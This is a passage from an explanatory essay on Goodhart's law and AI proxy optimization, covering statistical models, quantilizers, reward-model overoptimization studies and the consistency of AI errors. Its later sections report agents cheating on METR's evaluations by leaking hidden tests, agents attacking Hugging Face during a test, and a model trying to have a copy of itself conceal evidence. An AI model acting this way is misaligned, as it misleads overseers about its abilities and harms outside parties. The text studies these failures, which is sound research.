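The results that limit the damage to uselessness assume that errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption seems to fail in practice, and they show that light tails no longer guarantee improvement without it. In their example, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all the others correctly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy options, so the survivors' average true value stops rising. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the calculation yields 1, because the better noisy options need smaller errors to pass the cutoff.)

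The same example produces harm if the noisy options are instead those with true values between −2 and −1. With a cutoff of 2, the options that pass have an average true value of about 1.6, so selection works well. With a cutoff of 4, the average is about −1, which is worse than the average of 0 from choosing at random, and it stays near −1 as the cutoff rises further. The harm occurs because the proxy is unreliable for bad options in particular, as in the earlier choice among ten actions. Neither bias nor heavy tails can explain it, because the errors are unbiased for every option and come from a bell curve.

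El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effects can be much worse when errors depend on true value. In their example, true value is never above 0 and averages −1. The errors average zero and have the same standard deviation for every option, but their tails are slightly heavier for worse options. The probability of an error of size x falls in proportion to 1/x⁵ for the best options and almost as slowly as 1/x⁴ for terrible ones. This difference hardly matters at ordinary scores, but at extreme scores it determines which options are selected, and their average true value falls without limit as the required score rises.

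*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* studies two kinds of dependence. In the first, true value and error follow a joint bell curve. Let a be the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be lower for better options. For a high cutoff m, the survivors' average true value is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If true value varies more than the error, a + c is positive whatever the covariance. True value among the survivors then keeps rising with the cutoff, even though its correlation with the proxy shrinks toward zero. The paper calls this benign Goodhart.

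The formula can also give a negative result. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.8, the survivors' true value falls by about 0.57 for each point added to the cutoff. But the proxy then also has a correlation of −0.68 with true value among ordinary options, so anyone who checked a reasonable sample would notice that higher scores went with lower true value. On a joint bell curve, a proxy that works in ordinary cases also works at the extremes, so harm that such a check would miss requires a different distribution.

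In the paper's second case, which has this pattern, true value is always positive and averages 1, and large errors occur almost only when it is close to 0. In one version, an option with true value g has an error above x with probability exp(−g(x² − 1)). The chance of an error above 10 is 37% for an option worth 0.01 and essentially zero for an option worth 1. As the cutoff rises, the true value of the options that pass it falls toward 0, the lowest possible level. This is harm relative to baseline, since a random choice would yield 1 on average.

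According to the paper, true value falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. In the version above, one option in 10,000 passes a cutoff of 100, and the options that pass have an average true value of 0.0001. Replacing x² with x³ makes the tail lighter, so one option in a million passes, and the average is 0.000001. But the second system is also 100 times more selective. In both versions, the average true value of the options that pass almost equals the share that pass, so two systems that compared the same number of options would do equally badly. The damage comes from the link between large errors and low true value, while the weight of the tail affects how high the winning score is.

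### How omitted values run down

Shared resources can create such a link. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes that people value, such as the diversity of the videos on a website or the well-being of its users. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. A system gradually changes the world to raise a proxy that counts only some of them. The paper proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that maximizing such a proxy drives whatever it omits to the lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

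The paper's main example is a content recommendation platform. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the proxy counts only those two. The table shows one possible path, with starting values chosen for illustration.

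| Stage | Revenue + engagement (proxy) | Diversity + well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Spare resources used | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Best balance | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Diversity and well-being at 1 each | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the system puts spare resources to use, and everyone benefits. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being, which also helps for a while. After the best balance, each further gain in the proxy lowers true value. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers true value by almost 2. The platform's true value ends up lower than it began, although optimization raised it for most of the way to the highest proxy score.

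Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large for every incomplete proxy and every method of optimization if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. As with happiness and beauty earlier, the harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 2, the platform would end up better off than it started.

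Reviewers of the paper had doubts about how much this shows. In the peer-review record on NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* page (2020), one reviewer summarized the theorem as roughly meaning that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. The meta-review listed relevance to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns.

Neth objects that the first condition rules out any measure of true value that has a lowest possible level, even though optimizing a proxy can obviously do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Whether optimization does harm also depends on the trade-offs between attributes. In one of his examples, two attributes compete for resources, so that gaining a unit of one always means giving up a unit of the other, and people value the attribute in the proxy twice as much as the omitted one. Every exchange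 the system makes is then an improvement, and maximizing the proxy also maximizes true value. On the platform, by contrast, each further gain in revenue or engagement requires giving up more of the omitted attributes than the previous gain did.

### A rare plan with the wrong score

A system that picks from a list of plans can do the same kind of damage without gradually using anything up. Suppose the true values of ordinary plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy scores these plans correctly. But one plan in 1,000 scores 10 and is really worth −10, perhaps because it makes a disaster look like a success. The system generates a number of plans at random and carries out the highest-scoring one.

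| Plans compared | Chance that a bad plan wins | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true value | Standard deviation of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −5.1 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 10 | −10 | 0.1 |

A bad plan wins whenever the list contains one, so its chance of winning is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n plans. Comparing ten plans instead of one is a clear improvement. Comparing 100 gives almost the same average as comparing ten, but the winner is an excellent plan worth around 2.5 about nine times in ten and a disaster worth −10 the rest of the time. With 10,000 plans, the winner is almost certain to be a disaster.

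In this example, moderate optimization pressure creates a long tail of bad outcomes while the average stays well above the baseline. Strong pressure lowers the average and makes the outcome more predictable than with no optimization. The average true value peaks at about 1.7 when the system compares around 35 plans, and falls below that of a random choice at around 250.

The errors don't have a heavy tail, since no plan's score exceeds its true value by more than 20. Selection does harm because the only overestimated plans are the bad ones, which are worth −10. If they were worth 0 instead, a system that compared 10,000 plans would get about 0 on average, so selection would be useless but not harmful.

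Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem. Across all plans, the proxy and true value have a correlation of 0.82. Someone who checked 100 random plans would have a 90% chance of finding no errors and might conclude that the proxy was perfect. If the bad plan were one in a million, finding it would take even more testing, and the system could compare about a thousand times as many plans before the average collapsed.

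The simulated recommender mentioned near the start behaves similarly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each with a proxy that underestimated how strongly past recommendations change a user's preferences. The proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true value. The best version had a true value of 56,539, while the version with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986. This shows that choosing by the proxy missed most of the achievable value, but not that choosing at random would have done better, because the comparison is with the best version rather than a typical one.

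*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The rare-plan example supports this, because its breaking point depends on how common the bad plans are, and tests on ordinary plans seldom show that. The paper also argues that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because a real system's errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions that more favourable outcomes require. The theorems don't establish this, because they show what follows from particular patterns of error without showing how often real systems have them, and the worst outcomes also require specific conditions.

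### Limiting the search

If extreme selection causes the harm, developers could limit how far a system optimizes or what it may change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that must leave unchanged every attribute omitted from its objective. On the recommendation platform, such a system would use the spare resources and stop at a true value of 19.5, close to the best possible 20. But it would have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

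They also consider letting people change the proxy as the system works, so that it always counts the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing the proxy. Without the assumption about waste, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the system off at once. Neth objects that this remedy requires people to measure everything that matters, when they use proxies because they can't. He suggests a less demanding rule of stopping the system whenever things start to get worse. People would need to know only whether true value was rising or falling, though he admits even this can be hard to tell. In the example with the rare plan, a system that compared 100 plans would usually produce excellent results and give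 no warning before the first disaster.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different kind of limit, called a quantilizer. The abstract of her paper, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a baseline, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, and ranks these actions by their proxy score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 10% when q = 0.1.

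This limits how much more likely any action can become. If an action has probability p in the baseline, its probability is p/q if it falls within the top fraction and zero if it falls outside. No harmful action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, however high its score. If harm is never negative, the expected harm obeys the same limit:

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the baseline.

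The developers only need a baseline in which harm is rare enough, so they don't need to know which actions are harmful or how the proxy mis-scores them.

In the example with one bad plan in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a bad plan 1% of the time, and the average true value is about 1.6. Taking the best of ten plans also makes any plan at most ten times as likely, but averages only 1.4. The quantilizer does better because it gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows. No other method with the same limit gets a higher average proxy score. *Quantilization*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, lists a 2015 post by Taylor whose title states a result of this kind.

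A quantilizer would also prevent the trick that defeats the KL penalty. In that case, training raised the probability of a set of answers from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise it to at most 10⁻¹⁷, because it limits the increase for each answer separately. The KL penalty limits only the overall change in behaviour, so a few very rare answers can become far more common.

The limit applies to good plans as well as bad ones, so the protection can also make results worse. If the proxy were correct for every plan, the best of 10,000 would be worth about 3.9, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would average about 1.75. The loss can be far greater when a task needs a very unusual plan. If only one baseline plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer would find it at most once in 100,000 attempts, even if the proxy identified the cure perfectly. A smaller q makes success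 more likely but weakens the protection by the same factor.

Choosing q well also requires knowing roughly how common the bad plans are. In the example, q = 0.03 would be close to ideal, with an average true value of about 1.9. With q = 0.001, the top fraction would contain only bad plans, and the average would be −10. A developer who knew only that bad plans were rare couldn't tell which q was better.

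The limit also doesn't guarantee a better result than the baseline. If the bad plan were worth −10,000 instead of −10, a random choice would have an average true value of −10, but the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would average about −98. It improves on a random choice only if the bad plan is worth more than about −190. A disaster people could never recover from might be much worse than that on any reasonable scale, so the baseline would have to make it extremely rare for the quantilizer to do better than a random choice.

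Repeated use weakens the protection further. A 1% risk of disaster may be acceptable for one decision, but over 100 independent decisions it becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 9.5% for random choices from the baseline. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the system chooses each one separately with q = 0.1, that sequence can be up to ten billion times as likely as under the baseline. Developers could apply the limit to the whole sequence instead, but they would then need a baseline for entire sequences. The LessWrong entry describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

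## Evidence that AI systems exploit imperfect measures

Whether such limits are worth their drawbacks depends on how far real training and search go. If AI systems never reach the options that a proxy badly overrates, the harmful cases in the mathematics are only possibilities. Researchers had often seen language models get worse after too much optimization, but measuring this carefully was expensive because people had to judge huge numbers of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found a cheaper way to measure it.

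### Where the true score peaks

Gao and colleagues copied a common method of training AI assistants. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answer people will prefer. Its score then serves as the proxy. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and treated its scores as true value. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models.

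They did this in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the language model itself. They used the square root of the KL divergence, d, to measure how far each method moved the answers from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking from 100 answers gives a d of about 1.9.

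With the original model's average gold score set to 0, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors take over. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, peaking at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

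The benefit of optimizing is gone only when the curve falls back to 0. For best-of-n, that happens at twice the peak's d, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. The table shows how many answers this corresponds to.

| Answers compared at the peak | Answers compared when the benefit is gone |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 740 |
| 100 | About 5 million |
| 1,000 | About 50 billion |

A poor proxy's gold score peaks early, so an ordinary amount of sampling could make answers worse than the baseline. With a better proxy, hardly anyone would draw enough answers for that to happen, and nobody has tested the formula that far. Reinforcement learning could reach that point much sooner. Its curve returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the d at which it peaks, and d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps when the researchers did not penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour.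 If the formula holds, a developer who trained for about three times the ideal length would lose all the gains from training.

Larger reward models and more comparisons made the proxy more robust, while a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that a more capable model does not necessarily exploit a proxy more. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

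One example from Gao and colleagues is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado. The proxy scored it much higher than the sponge, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. A single answer taken without any selection, a confused passage about mussels and clams, scored lower still, at −0.52. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model is also only a proxy for what people want, and they acknowledge that their design leaves out this second source of error.

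If the proxy's errors had followed a bell curve and been independent of true value, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because optimization produced answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. In an example of this problem, called extremal Goodhart, a reward model might correctly learn that longer answers are better among ordinary answers, but keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

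### The tails of reward models

Another possible explanation is that reward models occasionally make enormous errors, which would be enough to make selection useless. Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this in two openly available reward models, a small one based on Pythia and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They tested both on 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and also tested Starling on 16,000 passages written by Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary language model.

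The scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. Starling's scores for random text included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. But its scores for Llama's passages, which are closer to the text a reward model is used on in practice, roughly followed a bell curve.

Because random samples rarely contain extreme cases, Kwa and colleagues also used a search program to construct text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best text it found was so unnatural that Llama would almost never write it. If Llama gave this text 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13, roughly the same as picking the best of 1.7 million answers. So they did not find the kind of rare, enormously overrated answer that would let a model raise its average score a lot with little KL divergence.

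These tests have limits. A sample of 16,000 passages reveals little about answers that turn up once in a million, and the search program covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also measured scores rather than errors, although light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. Light tails make the fall in the gold score harder to explain, unless the errors depended on true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably did, because whatever earns an answer an undeserved score may also make it worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

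### How often selection backfires

As selection gets stronger, the true score can rise and then fall, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possibilities. The score can also rise steadily, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Whether or Where?* of how often selection goes wrong. They paired each of 13 reward models with each of five sets of tasks whose answers a computer can check, making 65 combinations. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and programming, and each question had 32 answers to choose from.

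In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The exceptions were six of the 13 reward models on programming, four of which showed clear losses as the number of answers increased to 32.

| Reward model, on programming tasks | Effect of comparing more answers | Drop in share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | Best at 2 answers, then worse | 5.9 percentage points |
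| Nemotron-340B | Worse from the start | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | Worse from the start | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | Worse from the start | 17.1 points |

In the last three rows, picking an answer at random would have been better than using the reward model to pick one. On the optimists' view, such harm relative to baseline should be rare, and it was rare here, at least with up to 32 answers. In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues compared up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, using four reward models and two sets of problems. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations showed a clear decline.

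The three reward models that did damage from the start were bad at judging programs, which an ordinary test would have shown, so they differ from the usual case of a good proxy that fails at extreme scores. Gui and colleagues compared several ways to predict where limiting the number of answers would help, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure based only on the top-scoring answers scored 0.98, and the usual measure of how well a reward model ranks answers scored 0.97. The usual measure may not always work this well, because in one of their simulations a proxy with a ranking accuracy of 83% still failed at high scores.

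A third measure, the spread of the highest scores, got only 0.36. This makes the earlier tail measurements less reassuring, because the distribution of scores alone doesn't show whether the top-scoring answers are good. Starling-7B had one of the largest losses in the table, although it may not be the version that Kwa and colleagues found to be mostly light-tailed.

Gui and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to limit the number of answers for each combination that looked risky. They chose the limits using half of the data and checked the result on the other half. In the six problem combinations, the limits raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points. Developers can therefore sometimes locate the breaking point in advance if they have questions with known answers and stay within the range they have tested, which partly contradicts the claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously*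 that nobody can.

Outside that range, the claim is still strong. A test with 32 answers would almost certainly miss a flaw that affects only one answer in 10,000, like the one in the earlier repeated-sampling example.

### What a better proxy can buy

Developers can improve a proxy that is too weak for the amount of search, but the returns may diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose from as many as 8,192 answers.

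Aouad and colleagues first derived a limit on how much selection can help. In their model, true value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over an unselected answer can be at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so more search cannot make up for too little data. More data also helps slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%.

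In the experiments, the highest gold score that each proxy reached rose with √(ln M), as the theory predicted. For the smallest proxy, a formula using ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact relation is uncertain. The results also assume stopping at the best number of answers, which the researchers could identify because they had the gold scores. The formula describes a limit on the benefit of selection and does not predict that further search will do harm.

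Developers can also replace the proxy during training, by collecting new human judgments about the answers the model now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve. If each new reward model works as well as the first, dividing the training into k rounds gives

gold score = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

With four rounds, the peak is four times as high and comes at four times the distance. But this extrapolates from their fitted curve, and they expected the extrapolation to fail beyond some number of rounds. Later rounds might also be harder, because people have to judge less familiar answers whose flaws are harder to see.

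### When the system attacks the test

Best-of-n uses the proxy only to select among answers that the language model generates without information about what the proxy rewards. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and reacting to the results, can look for flaws in the scoring.

METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

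METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its preliminary submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR's estimate depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

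| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which shows unusually directly how far a score can be from the performance it is supposed to measure. This does not mean that the model's real ability was 24 times lower than its score. The longest tasks take people about a day, so any figure above 270 hours is an extrapolation from a few difficult tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every otherwise usable attempt at them. It might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. But METR may also have missed some cheating, in which case even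 11.3 hours could be too high. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

Nor did METR's evaluation show what caused the cheating. Training that rewards passing tests is a plausible cause, but METR did not compare versions of the model with more and less of it. It notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

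Even with every detected cheat counted as a failure, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was a very capable model. Transformer reports that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a strong Anthropic model, though below Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anyone relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score would be badly disappointed, but the model could still do a lot of useful work with proper checks.

The same gap can appear when people optimize a model's instructions rather than the model itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a result by Wahi (2026) in which a modified prompt raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The higher score was useless as a sign of progress because the explanations imitated the expected wording, while the model's precision at identifying defects neither improved nor got worse.

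Agents can also cause trouble outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

### How much the incidents prove

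The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. That is too many to dismiss as a single accident, but the rate depends on how many tasks the agents carried out. Forty-four incidents would be about one in 230 if the agents had carried out 10,000 tasks, and less than one in two million if they had carried out 100 million.

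The published cases are also a selected sample, because people investigate and report the most striking ones. Someone who judged AI agents by these cases would overestimate how alarming their behaviour usually is, just as someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to overestimate its value (the optimizer's curse). There may also be errors in the other direction, because incidents that nobody notices go unreported. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically, which would help with both problems if they also recorded how many tasks their agents had carried out without trouble.

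Even with good records, a fall in the reported rate of bad behaviour could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that their monitoring had stopped working. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

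The controlled experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers reported every combination they tested. Their results for ordinary selection are less alarming, with clear harm in a few cases and benefit in most. But the experiments involve much less optimization than the training of a leading model. Choosing the best of 32 answers is 5 bits of optimization, and choosing the best of 60,000 is about 16. No such figure exists for the optimization that produced GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence is not a fair way to compare different methods of optimization.

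### Lost usefulness and harm to people

Most of the damage in these studies is less useful answers. When a poor reward model chooses a program, the program is more likely to be wrong, and the person who asked for it loses time. People could get hurt if they used it untested in a hospital or a power station, but none of these experiments measured that. The experiments defined true value as the share of correct answers or the score from a gold model. A reward model that does worse than random choice on a programming test is evidence that selection can make results worse, but not that it tends to produce catastrophes.

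Cheating on a test can do more harm if people trust the result. A company might give work to an agent that cannot do it reliably, or believe that a safety problem is fixed when the agent has only learned to pass the safety test. METR's evaluators avoided such errors by looking for cheating and refusing to rely on the inflated score.

The attack on Hugging Face is closer to what the pessimists predict. The company had no part in the test, and people valued its security, which an ordinary test score would not measure. The incident therefore supports the argument that searching for a high score can damage what the score omits, although it fell far short of the loss of control over resources that Russell and Yudkowsky describe.

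Evidence about answers may not carry over to agents. The worst answer to a mathematics question is a wrong one, so even very strong selection can do only limited harm. An agent that can run programs and reach other computers has many more ways to raise its score, and some of them affect people outside the evaluation. In the earlier examples of happiness and beauty and of the video platform, the damage depended on how far the omitted values could fall. For an agent, that depends largely on what its developers allow it to access and whether those restrictions hold.

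## Whether AI failures are systematic or scattered

An AI system should tend to fail in the same way each time it attempts a task if a search favours options that its proxy scores too highly, and in different ways if AI is merely unpredictable. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same task many times. The closest to a direct test is *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, some of them at the AI developer Anthropic.

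### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models each answer it twice. Statisticians split a model's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
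|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 11 and 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts, calculated as variance divided by error. For a set of questions, they divide the total variance by the total error. "Bias" here means any consistent difference from the target, so it can result from ignorance as well as from a wrong goal.

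Multiple-choice answers have no ordinary average, so the researchers treat each answer as a set of probabilities over the options. Their main formula compares these sets using KL divergence, and they report similar results with squared differences. For programming tasks, they record which tests the model's code passes.

### What the researchers found

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and openly available Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All are well behind today's leading models. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples before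 each question, so the variance includes sensitivity to those examples.

The researchers then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length on GPQA, SWE-bench and the safety questions. Bias can't be measured on open-ended safety questions, because they have no single right answer, but the answers to these also generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. In one example, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

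Model size had a more mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, but the trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small neural networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer was a simple program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Both kinds of error were smaller in larger networks, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

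Finally, they took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. In the second row of the table, averaging ten independent answers would reduce the variance from 1 to 0.1, but the error would still be 4.1. An agent often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

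Training a model to answer consistently does not reliably remove bias either. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that, on average across models with various faults, such training lowered the rate of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) by 9.1 percentage points but raised the rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 4.2 points. The results differed widely between training runs.

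Newer agents also vary a lot from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on 32 programming scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score hardly changed between runs (mean 67.3 out of 100, standard deviation 0.9), so it did not reflect most of this inconsistency.

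*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several agents and found that scores changed on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the agent. When a score changed, it usually fell if the agent had originally passed the task and rose if it had failed. This resembles the optimizer's curse, since someone who looks only at the successful runs will overestimate how well the agent does next time.

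### Whether long reasoning causes the variation

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the link between longer reasoning and more varied errors might only reflect the difficulty of the questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore separated a model's longer-than-usual answers to each GPQA question from its shorter ones, and grouped its attempts at each SWE-bench task in the same way by number of actions. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were considerably more varied in the longer group.

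This comparison holds the question fixed, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the variation. But the extra reasoning may not be the cause. It could be, since a long argument could end up at any of the options, while a short one might make only one or two look plausible. But a model might also reason for longer because it is already confused. When the researchers used the models' settings to make them reason more, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which is some evidence that unusually long reasoning is a symptom of confusion rather than its cause.

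Comparisons between models can also give the opposite result. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the models with the longest chains of reasoning varied least on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. But the paper measured how much a model's accuracy varied, not what share of its error came from variation.

Variation between runs can still warn of errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs by AI agents. An agent was right 82–87% of the time on tasks where it followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% of the time where it followed four or more. Task difficulty explains part of this gap. Among easy tasks, the gap was 16.5 percentage points for Google's Gemini and about zero for Claude. Repeating a task can therefore reveal some scattered errors, but not a mistake that a model makes every time.

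### A high share can hide a large systematic error

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it does not show how large the bias or the variance is. A model with a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1 scores 10%. Another with a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 90 scores 90%, although its systematic error is slightly larger. The online essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would score almost 100% while making hardly any errors. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score 0%.

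The ratio also changes when many choices add up. The earlier example had 10,000 independent choices, each with an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. With a target of 0, the error-incoherence of a single choice is 99%. For the total, the squared bias is 1,000,000 and the variance is only 10,000, so error-incoherence is 1%.

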